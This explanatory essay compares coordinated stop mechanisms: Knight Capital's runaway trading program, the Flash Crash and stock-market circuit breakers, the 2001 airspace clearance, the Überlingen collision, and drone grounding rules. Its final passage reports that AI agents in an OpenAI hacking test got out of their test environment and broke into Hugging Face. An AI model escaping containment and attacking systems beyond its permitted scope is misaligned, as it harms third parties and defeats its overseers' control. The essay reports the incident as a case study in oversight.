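Waymo apologised at the hearing and took responsibility for the communication failures. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added, how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote staff it has for each car.

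Waymo's broader defence is that its cars prevent serious crashes. In its letter to Markey, the company reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million driverless miles. For San Francisco, it gives a reduction of 88%. These are Waymo's own calculations, but if they are even roughly right, they should affect how readily anyone orders the fleet to stop. Riders who lose a Waymo may travel with a human driver instead, so a needless suspension could cause injuries.

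The crash figures are of little use in judging how a fleet handles a blackout, though. A count of collisions does not include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, even if the patient dies. Crash rates are also averages over millions of miles in which the cars mostly had unrelated problems at different times. A company could have an excellent crash record and still be unprepared for hundreds of its cars needing help at once.

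## Knight Capital and the circuit breakers of the US stock market

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop one of its own trading programs, compared with the roughly 55 minutes Waymo took to suspend its service after the surge in requests began. The program made over 4 million unintended trades in that time, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight's staff had to work out what was happening and decide what to do while the program kept trading. The US stock market relies on circuit breakers, which halt trading under rules set in advance. In March 2020 they halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on four days within a ten-day period.

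### Forty-five minutes at Knight

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, investigated the failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges that could fill them. In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The new code also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

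Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so it would stop once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In late July 2012, a technician copying the new code onto SMARS's eight servers missed one of them. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

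When the market opened at 9.30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight still held these positions after the program stopped, and its loss on them came to about $10 million for each minute the program had run.

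Knight had a chance to prevent this, because from about 8.01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. They could not easily judge how serious this was because their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

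Knight spent most of the time before the shutdown deciding whether to stop the system. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse.

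The team was trying to repair SMARS, which required a correct diagnosis, when it needed to disconnect it. Senior staff knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, and that was enough reason to disconnect the system. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted service to customers, so engineers without such guidance had a reason to try another fix first.

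An automatic limit would have been much faster. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million a second

A limit that low might have halted the firm on ordinary days too. But even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If losses also grew steadily, Knight would have lost roughly $7 million instead of $460 million.

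### The market access rule and kill switches

Knight was already supposed to have such a limit. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied since July 2011. It requires any broker with a direct connection to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. The broker's system must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker has to review these controls every year, and its chief executive has to certify them.

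Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached SMARS, and the monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send faulty orders.

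According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the agency had brought under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which had already given every other broker a strong reason to check its systems.

Exchanges and brokers also offer kill switches, which cancel a trading firm's open orders and block new ones. A kill switch outside the firm's own software works even if that software has stopped responding to commands, unlike the messages that Summer Yue sent to OpenClaw from her phone. It mainly shortens the time a stop command takes to arrive. If a person has to press it, the firm can still spend 45 minutes deciding. A switch at one exchange leaves the firm free to trade on the others, so a broker that sends orders to many exchanges needs a control at the point where all its orders leave. Knight had a system that automatically shut down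 some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but SMARS had nothing similar.

The market access rule applies to the broker's connection, so orders that an AI agent places through a broker must pass the same checks as orders from a person or a conventional program. The checks require the broker to understand how much the agent could lose, but not why it is trading.

Knight's error would probably not have triggered the market-wide circuit breakers. These halt trading in response to a fall in a share index, and Knight was buying some stocks while selling others, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out.

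### Five seconds in Chicago

On 6 May 2010, by contrast, many traders and programs were selling at the same time. Share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. It began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official investigation, which found that a mutual fund company started a program at 2.32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or speed, so it sold faster as trading increased. By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000, and the number of contracts buyers were bidding for had fallen below 1% of its level that morning.

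The falling price then triggered stop-loss orders, which instruct an exchange to sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and these sales pushed the price down further. Terrence Duffy, chairman of CME Group, the Chicago company that runs the E-mini market, described the last second to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). He said sellers drove the price from just under 1,070 to 1,062. A stop-loss order for 150 contracts took it down to 1,060.25 and set off more orders, which took it to 1,059. That triggered another order for 150 contracts, and the price reached 1,056.

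CME's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds if stop-loss orders were about to move the price more than six points. It did so at 2:45:28. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the system completed no trades. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

A five-second pause is too short for people to investigate but long enough for other trading programs to send buy orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased after the pause. This is decent evidence that the pause helped, but it comes from one event, described partly by the company whose software triggered the pause. A rule that acts only after an unusually steep drop also tends to act near the bottom, so some recovery might have followed anyway.

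Nobody stopped the mutual fund's program, which FOW reports kept selling until 2:51 p.m., as the market rose. CME had halted the market in which the program was trading, so it did not need to identify the program, contact its owner or understand its instructions.

This worked because E-minis trade only on CME's system. Shares trade on many exchanges at once, and when the NYSE paused a share that afternoon, orders could go elsewhere. Duffy's testimony gives the times for three companies, converted here to New York time:

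| Share | NYSE pause | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2.45.52 | $39.37 at 2.47.15 |
| Accenture | 2.46.10 | $0.01 at 2.47.54 |
| 3M | 2.50.36 | $67.98 at 2.45.47 |

Duffy argued that the pauses had pushed orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, where prices fell further. That fits Procter & Gamble and Accenture but not 3M, which reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE paused it. Duffy also had an interest in showing that CME had handled the crash better than the stock exchanges. Still, no buyer thought Accenture was worth one cent, and a pause on one exchange could not prevent a trade at that price on another. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels.

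### One limit for the whole market

The stock exchanges had a shared circuit breaker in 2010, but it did not trigger. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 9.16% at its lowest, the SEC's chairman told Congress that month. The first threshold was a 10% fall, but it no longer applied after 2.30 p.m., when only a fall of 20% or more could have halted the market.

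Exchanges have had trouble choosing these thresholds since they introduced the first ones in 1988. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from large trading and investment firms, describes this history. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%. A presidential commission concluded that markets needed to agree on halts beforehand or face "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

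The first rule halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was then 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of the index. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points in 1997, but when the Dow fell that far on 27 October, the drop was only 4.54%. Trading stopped for half an hour. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found little sign that the market had been running out of buyers when the first halt began. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash.

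The present thresholds date from 2012. They measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later |
| 13% (Level 2) | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

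Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market only once a day.

The halt is automatic, with no official ordering it. The company that calculates the S&P 500 sends out a new value every second, and a central data processor, which already distributes prices for all the exchanges, compares each value with the thresholds. If the index has fallen 7%, the processor broadcasts a warning that the market has crossed Level 1. Each share's primary exchange, the one that lists it, then sends out a halt message for that share. All the other exchanges must obey the message, and the options exchanges must stop trading too.

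### Nearly 1,300 halts in one morning

After the Flash Crash, regulators also wanted a way to stop a single share from falling to one cent. In 2013, price bands, which the SEC describes as a more finely calibrated mechanism, replaced the first set of breakers for individual shares. Each share may trade only within a set range around its recent price. If the price moves to the edge of its band and does not come back, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. Pausing trading on every exchange fixed the problem that Accenture had in 2010.

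On the morning of 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds that hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange. The other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities.

The market-wide breaker might have replaced these separate halts with a single one, but it was not triggered because the index it relied on was out of date. According to the SEC staff's analysis, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8% by 9.35 a.m., which would have been enough for a Level 1 halt, but the published index had fallen only 5.2%. The index used prices from each share's primary exchange, and by 9.35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38%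 of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

Halting individual funds caused trouble because of how traders price them. A fund should cost about as much as the shares it holds. Trading firms normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They cannot do this safely if they do not know what the shares are worth, or if trading in either one might halt without warning. They then either withdraw or quote prices that protect them from losses, so the fund's price can swing to the edge of its band and cause another halt.

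Testimony from the time supports this. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that Eric Noll, the chief executive of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading, which kept the cycle going. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that another witness said five minutes was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle, so trading in some funds quickly stopped again.

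The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) shows, in its breakdown by trading volume, that 90 of 462 funds had at least one halt. Of those 90, 16 had exactly one halt and 50 had more than four, including one with 11. So for most of the affected funds, the first halt did not settle the price.

The clearest comparison is between three funds that all track the S&P 500. Two had no trading halts, and their spreads (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) widened to about six times normal. The third, the iShares fund, had two halts, and between the halts its spread briefly exceeded 250 times normal. Spreads in the E-mini market were only about 50% wider than usual that morning.

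This does not prove that the halts caused the damage, because a halt happens when a price is already moving abnormally. The iShares fund's wide spread and two halts may have had the same cause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the halts to a surge in trading volume and a withdrawal of firms willing to take the other side of trades. The halts could then have kept those firms away. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the bands had been effective at stopping trading, and blamed the exchanges' differing rules for restarting it. ICI had an interest in defending the funds, but some exchange executives agreed that the trading rules were at fault.

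Regulators mostly changed how trading restarts after a halt. An amendment recorded in the Federal Register (2017) keeps a share halted until its primary exchange has reopened it, even if that takes more than ten minutes. Other exchanges may not resume trading until the share has new price bands. Regulators did not make the number of halts a trigger for the market-wide breaker. Hundreds of halts in one morning suggest a common cause, so a breaker that counted them could have detected the trouble even while the index was wrong.

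### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold halted the market for the first time in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Level 1 halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34.13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35.44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30.01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12.56.17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came about a second after the opening, before most S&P 500 companies had started trading on their primary exchanges. The index evidently no longer had the delay that kept the breaker from triggering in 2015.

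Detection took about a second and the decision took no time. The halt messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options contracts, although the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts. The slowest step, and the only one that depended on a person, was stopping futures trading at CME. CME did not receive the central processor's data, so its staff waited to hear about each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four halts.

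People still had a part in the four halts of March 2020. On each of those days, the NYSE opened a call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%, and kept it open until every share was trading again. The exchanges had also rehearsed in tests that the data processors run four times a year. Each exchange must take part in at least two of these a year. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the halts.

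All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges' working group, whose members had designed and run the system, concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without harming it. The group's summary states that price quotations became about as stable after the halts as they had been in January 2020, before the crisis, but its detailed analysis shows this only for exchange-traded funds. Ordinary shares settled at the higher volatility typical of that spring.

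Outside studies also found mixed, but mostly favourable, effects. A study by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that after the halts returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. It also found that spreads widened, as Investment Executive reported. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an outcome for a group affected by an event with the change for an unaffected group. It found that volatility and spreads increased immediately after trading resumed, but that trading volume rose and more buyers came in for the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market overall.

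The market fell further after every halt, but the halts were not meant to stop prices from falling. The argument for them is that they gave buyers 15 minutes to work out what they were willing to pay. There were only four halts, all within ten days and amid emergency action by the Federal Reserve, so it is hard to say how the market would have behaved without them.

### Whether a known threshold attracts sellers

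Critics worry that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is supposed to interrupt. If traders know that trading will stop when the index has fallen 7%, those who want to sell may hurry to do so at 6%, and their selling pushes the index to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. It matters for any automatic stop whose rule is public, because the people or programs subject to the rule can plan around it.

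The main evidence that an approaching halt can increase selling comes from China. In 2016 a US advisory subcommittee cited signs that selling had intensified there as prices neared a 7% limit, because traders wanted to finish before the market closed. It recommended raising the American threshold to 10%. Many in the industry also believed that in the US market on 27 October 1997, the closeness of the second threshold, which would end trading for the day, had added to the selling after the first halt.

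WFE found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush. The working group added that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and then turned back, and that it fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. The one member of the group who had also served on the 2016 subcommittee no longer saw a need for a 10% threshold.

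These results are weaker than they appear. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to react to the approaching threshold. Before the fourth, on 18 March, the index fell gradually towards the 7% threshold over about two hours. A fall of 6% that reverses on one day is also little evidence of what traders would do on another.

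Both sets of evidence may be right, because the risk to a trader caught by a halt depends on how long it lasts. A trader who fails to sell before a 15-minute halt can sell soon afterwards, but one who fails to sell before the market closes for the day has to wait overnight. This would explain why the effect seemed to appear in China and in 1997 but not in March 2020. It also suggests that the 20% threshold is the American one most likely to prompt early selling. The market has not reached that threshold since the present rules began, and the working group drew no conclusion about it for lack of data.

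### Why the whole market can stop

A market-wide halt avoids the hardest parts of a coordinated stop, which are identifying and contacting all the people and programs that are trading, because it acts on the exchanges instead. Once the exchanges stop matching orders, no trader can complete a trade there. A group of AI agents that all decided to sell for the same mistaken reason would have to stop along with everyone else, even if nobody knew who was running them.

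A trading halt works only if traders cannot trade elsewhere. In 2010 they could get around a pause at the NYSE by sending orders to another exchange. The market-wide rule covers every American stock exchange and FINRA, the body that supervises brokers, so it also applies to trades that brokers arrange outside an exchange. Membership is a condition of doing business, so a firm cannot choose to keep trading during a halt.

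The exchanges also share a single measurement, the S&P 500. The working group considered using the price of a heavily traded fund or futures contract instead, but preferred the index because one large order can briefly distort the price of a single product. Relying on one number is also risky, as the out-of-date index showed in 2015, and the group recommended a second, independent calculation as a backup.

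Finally, the exchanges decided in advance when trading should stop. They have changed their minds several times about whether the threshold should be 5%, 7% or 10%, but they had years to discuss it. Knight's engineers had to decide whether to repair or disconnect SMARS while it was making nearly 1,500 trades a second.

A halted market is also in a tolerable safe state, because shares can be left untraded during the halt. Aircraft cannot be left in the air, so the controllers who cleared American airspace on 11 September 2001 had to find each one a runway. A halt still harms anyone who urgently needs to sell, and Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions would have been just as dangerous to the firm with the market closed.

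The arrangement covers only part of the day, because the index thresholds apply from 9.30 a.m. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, points out that the markets have no coordinated halt rules before the opening. E-minis had already hit their overnight limit, a 5% fall, before three of the four halts in March 2020. They could not trade any lower, but shares and funds could still trade before the opening, when the largest S&P 500 fund moved across a range of up to 10%. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7% to match the stock market's first threshold.

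## Clearing American airspace on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft in roughly two and a half hours, on an order nobody had given before. Every aircraft had a pilot, so the day tested whether people can carry out a coordinated stop but provides little evidence about whether machines would obey one. Less than a year later, two aircraft collided over southern Germany because their crews followed conflicting instructions for avoiding each other.

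### From one region to the whole country

The FAA directed traffic through 22 regional centres. A national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw the daily flow of traffic, and headquarters in Washington was above both. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff report for the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructs what each level knew and did.

At 8.24 a.m. a hijacker on American Airlines Flight 11 said over the radio, "We have some planes." The controller at Boston Center could not make out the words. Another transmission seconds later convinced him that the plane had been hijacked, but a single hijacking did not justify clearing the airspace. Boston Center had a specialist replay the tape. By 9.05, when two airliners had already hit the World Trade Center, it had confirmed that the hijacker said "planes", in the plural.

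The orders that followed covered more and more of the country. The times below come from the Commission's staff and from the FAA's chronology.

| Time | Order | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.04 | No departures from airports in Boston Center's area | Boston Center |
| 9.05 | No flights into, out of or through New York Center's airspace | New York Center |
| 9.08 | No takeoffs anywhere in the country for flights to or through that airspace | FAA |
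| 9.25 | No civilian takeoffs anywhere | Command Center |
| 9.42 | Every aircraft in the air must land at the nearest airport | Command Center |

Before the Command Center ordered a nationwide ground stop at 9.25, one of its managers had asked headquarters whether it wanted one. Executives were still discussing it when the Command Center issued the order. At 9.42 the Command Center learned from television that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered aircraft to land. The FAA puts that order at 9.45.

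It was Sliney's first day in the job. At a 9/11 Commission hearing (2004), a commissioner asked why he had not gone through the usual command structure. "I believed I had the authority to do those things," he answered. He saw the national ground stop as an extension of the regional ones, and said his supervisors and specialists had helped him decide to order planes to land. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator at the time, agreed that the Command Center had the authority, since it made smaller decisions of this kind every day.

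Other accounts give more credit to senior officials. The aviation publication AIN (2007) reported a government claim that the transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered all traffic down at 9.25. The Commission's version is probably more reliable, because its staff had recordings and sworn testimony. Pilots heard the order from the controller they were already talking to, whoever had made the decision, and nobody was telling them to stay in the air.

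### How 4,500 aircraft got the order

Alan Peterson, a private pilot, was an hour from his destination in Maryland when a controller told him by radio to land immediately at the nearest available airport. He landed at College Park, a few miles from Washington, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Price Too High*.

Thousands of pilots could get this message quickly because many controllers were sending it at once. One controller in Indianapolis had 15 aircraft in his sector that morning. If every controller had 15 and needed 15 seconds to call each one, all 4,500 aircraft would have their orders in under four minutes, while one person calling them in turn would need almost 19 hours.

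Delivery took longer in practice, because controllers also had to find runways for large jets and keep the diverted aircraft apart. Levin (2002), in *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*, reported that they normally sent about 20 aircraft an hour to new destinations. In the first 15 minutes after the order they rerouted more than 1,100. Almost 75% of the aircraft landed within an hour, or nearly one a second:

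4,500 × 0.75 ÷ 3,600 seconds = 0.94 landings a second

The rest took another hour and a half. The FAA recorded the airspace over the 48 contiguous states as clear of commercial and private flights at 12.15 p.m. Getting the aircraft safely on the ground was therefore the longest step, and faster communication could have shortened it only slightly.

The FAA already had what a coordinated stop needs. Flight plans served as a register of flights, and transponders (devices that transmit an aircraft's identity and altitude) kept it up to date. Each registered flight had a controller responsible for it and a radio frequency for reaching it. Pilots could fly to an unfamiliar airport without detailed instructions, and everyone knew that the safe state was on the ground.

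The FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, told Congress that 4,873 aircraft had been flying under instrument rules, but she had no count of those whose pilots were navigating by sight. The agency later gave a total of 4,546. AIN cited field reports that aircraft were still landing as late as 2.07 p.m., nearly two hours after the airspace was officially clear.

Controllers were also lucky that the weather was excellent almost everywhere and that most of the morning's first flights from the West Coast had not taken off. Levin reported that by late afternoon there could have been 7,500 aircraft in the air.

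Controllers had almost no recent practice at clearing the airspace. In September 1962, during a military exercise called Sky Shield III, hundreds of Air Force training jets flew airline routes so that controllers could rehearse landing them at short notice. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day Nobody Flew* (2006) says that controllers soon stopped practising and that everyone had forgotten the procedure by 2001.

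A 1971 plan known as SCATANA also provided for the military to take control of the airspace. According to AIN, FAA officials probably did not know it existed. Following it to the letter would have been dangerous, because it was designed for an attack by Soviet bombers and called for switching off the navigation aids that airliners needed to land. General Eberhart, who commanded NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, told the Commission that NORAD could not have kept several thousand airliners apart with its radars, so taking over would have made things worse. At around 11 a.m. he put into effect a modified plan that kept the navigation aids on and left the FAA in charge of traffic.

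### The delays before the order

Thirty-seven minutes passed between Boston Center's confirmation of the word "planes" and the order to land. All four hijacked aircraft had taken off before the first crash, so a quicker ban on departures after that crash would not have kept any of them on the ground. But the crew of United Airlines Flight 93 had control until 9.28. A landing order issued at 9.10 might have saved the flight, or might only have made the hijackers act sooner.

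A warning could have reached that crew too. Boston Center told its own controllers to advise pilots to tighten cockpit security, and asked the Command Center to have controllers nationwide do the same. The Commission's staff found no evidence that the Command Center passed the warning on. Sliney testified that he never heard about the request. A colleague had taken over his desk and telephone so that Sliney could concentrate on operations.

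The order to land depended on pilots who would obey it. United 93's hijackers ignored it and flew on for 21 minutes, until the aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania as passengers fought to retake it. Dealing with an aircraft like that was the military's job, and the FAA told the military very little:

- The air defence sector responsible for the north-east had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking, the most it got for any of the four.
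- At 9.21 the FAA told it that American 11 was still flying towards Washington, more than half an hour after that aircraft had hit the north tower. Fighters took off from Virginia in response.
- It learned that American 77 was missing at 9.34, three minutes before the crash at the Pentagon, and only because it had called the FAA about something else.
- It first heard about United 93 at 10.07, four minutes after the crash.

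At 9.49 the Command Center asked headquarters whether to request fighters for United 93. The official on the line did not know, and added that "everybody just left the room". Under the procedure, such a request had to go through the Pentagon's command centre, with approval at the highest levels. The FAA was mostly absent from the Pentagon's conference call, and a naval officer who ran the call testified that the two sides' secure telephones had compatibility problems. The FAA had its own call for hijackings, and Belger assumed without checking that the Pentagon was listening to it.

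Controllers talked to pilots all day, so they would have noticed immediately if their channel to the pilots had failed. The FAA and the Pentagon used their link mainly in emergencies, so they didn't discover its faults until 11 September.

Afterwards, the FAA set up dedicated lines to NORAD and a telephone conference that stays open around the clock. But at the 2004 hearing, Sliney described a recent case in which an unidentified aircraft was approaching New York at 300 knots. NORAD asked whether he was requesting fighters, and he did not know if he was allowed to. By the time he had an answer, the aircraft, which turned out to be on a photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

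### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Lake Constance. They collided above the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had a working Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is designed to prevent mid-air collisions.

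The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains how TCAS works. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to calculate their distance, their altitude and the time left until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew when 48 seconds remain and at 35 seconds issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. Two aircraft closing at 720 knots are seven nautical miles apart at that point.

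The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking a controller first. The vertical gap between the aircraft grows by 50 feet every second if both crews comply, but does not grow if both descend at the same rate.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
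|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS's instruction, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

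The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller was alone, covering two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alert and his telephones. A German controller saw the danger on his own radar and tried three times to call, but couldn't get through.

Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. They would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

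Both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do. The Tupolev's manual ranked a controller's instructions above TCAS, and the equipment maker's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. The same conflict between TCAS and a controller's instructions had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Air Lines jets in January 2001. Japan's recommendations reached ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a few weeks after Überlingen.

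In new provisions that applied from 27 November 2003, ICAO stressed that pilots must follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. There is good reason to rank TCAS above the controller once it issues an advisory, because it gives instructions to both aircraft, whereas the controller in Zurich had spoken to only one and did not know what TCAS had told the other.

Giving TCAS instructions precedence does not help if pilots misunderstand them. A later review found that some pilots had changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction after hearing "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The next version of TCAS used "Level off, level off" instead.

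These two cases show that emergency orders can come from more than one source, but everyone needs to agree beforehand on which source takes priority. In 2001 several people gave orders, but each order extended the one before, and pilots heard them all from their controllers. Over Überlingen, the controller and TCAS were both legitimate sources, and the crews had learned different rules about which to obey. The ranking can also change with the time available. Controllers direct airliners for nearly the whole flight, but TCAS takes priority in the last 35 seconds before a possible collision. A pilot obeying an order to land would still have to climb if TCAS issued a climb instruction.

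### Who can ground every drone in an area

American regulations now specify much of what officials improvised in 2001. Under the eCFR's *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006), NORAD's commander or its regional commanders can restrict or clear the airspace over the contiguous states and Alaska. They can do this on their own authority in a declared air defence emergency, but in lesser emergencies the departments of defence, homeland security and transportation must agree that restrictions are warranted. The commander who declares ESCAT has the final say on how far the measures go. Every regional centre must keep a plan for landing or diverting all its aircraft, and the agencies must test the arrangements at least once a year.

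The plan covers civil air traffic in general and lets the commander decide which types of operation may continue, so it appears broad enough to include drones. Getting the order to them is harder, because a drone has no pilot on board to hear a radio broadcast and its supervisor may be in an office with no aviation radio. The Command Center passes the order to the regional centres, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. Controllers then broadcast it on air traffic frequencies, according to the FAA manual text in Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*.

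Part 108, the FAA's proposed drone rule, would provide some of what is missing. *New FAA Regulations*, by the training company Drone U, says each operator would have a supervisor with final authority over its fleet. If the authorities had a current list of these supervisors, fifty calls might be enough to reach thousands of drones. Drones would also have to transmit an identity signal, which would help the authorities find those still flying but would not carry an order to them. A companion proposal, Part 146, covers automated data service providers, according to Commercial UAV News. They could relay a grounding order to many operators at once if the final rules required it.

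*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Part 108 was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. According to DroneXL (2026), its most disputed provision concerns which aircraft must give way when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. The FAA asked for further comments on right-of-way in January (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). As with TCAS, pilots and drone software will have to follow the same rule, whichever one the FAA chooses.

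Each supervisor would also need a way to land the whole fleet at once, and the drones would need somewhere to land. In 2001, "land at the nearest airport" was enough instruction for every pilot. No order that short would work for delivery drones over a city, because the nearest flat surface may be a road.

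## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were inside its systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked another company, whereas the controllers who cleared American airspace in 2001 knew about nearly every flight and could talk to its pilot. OpenAI also had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when on-call staff investigated an alert about an earlier run of the same test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

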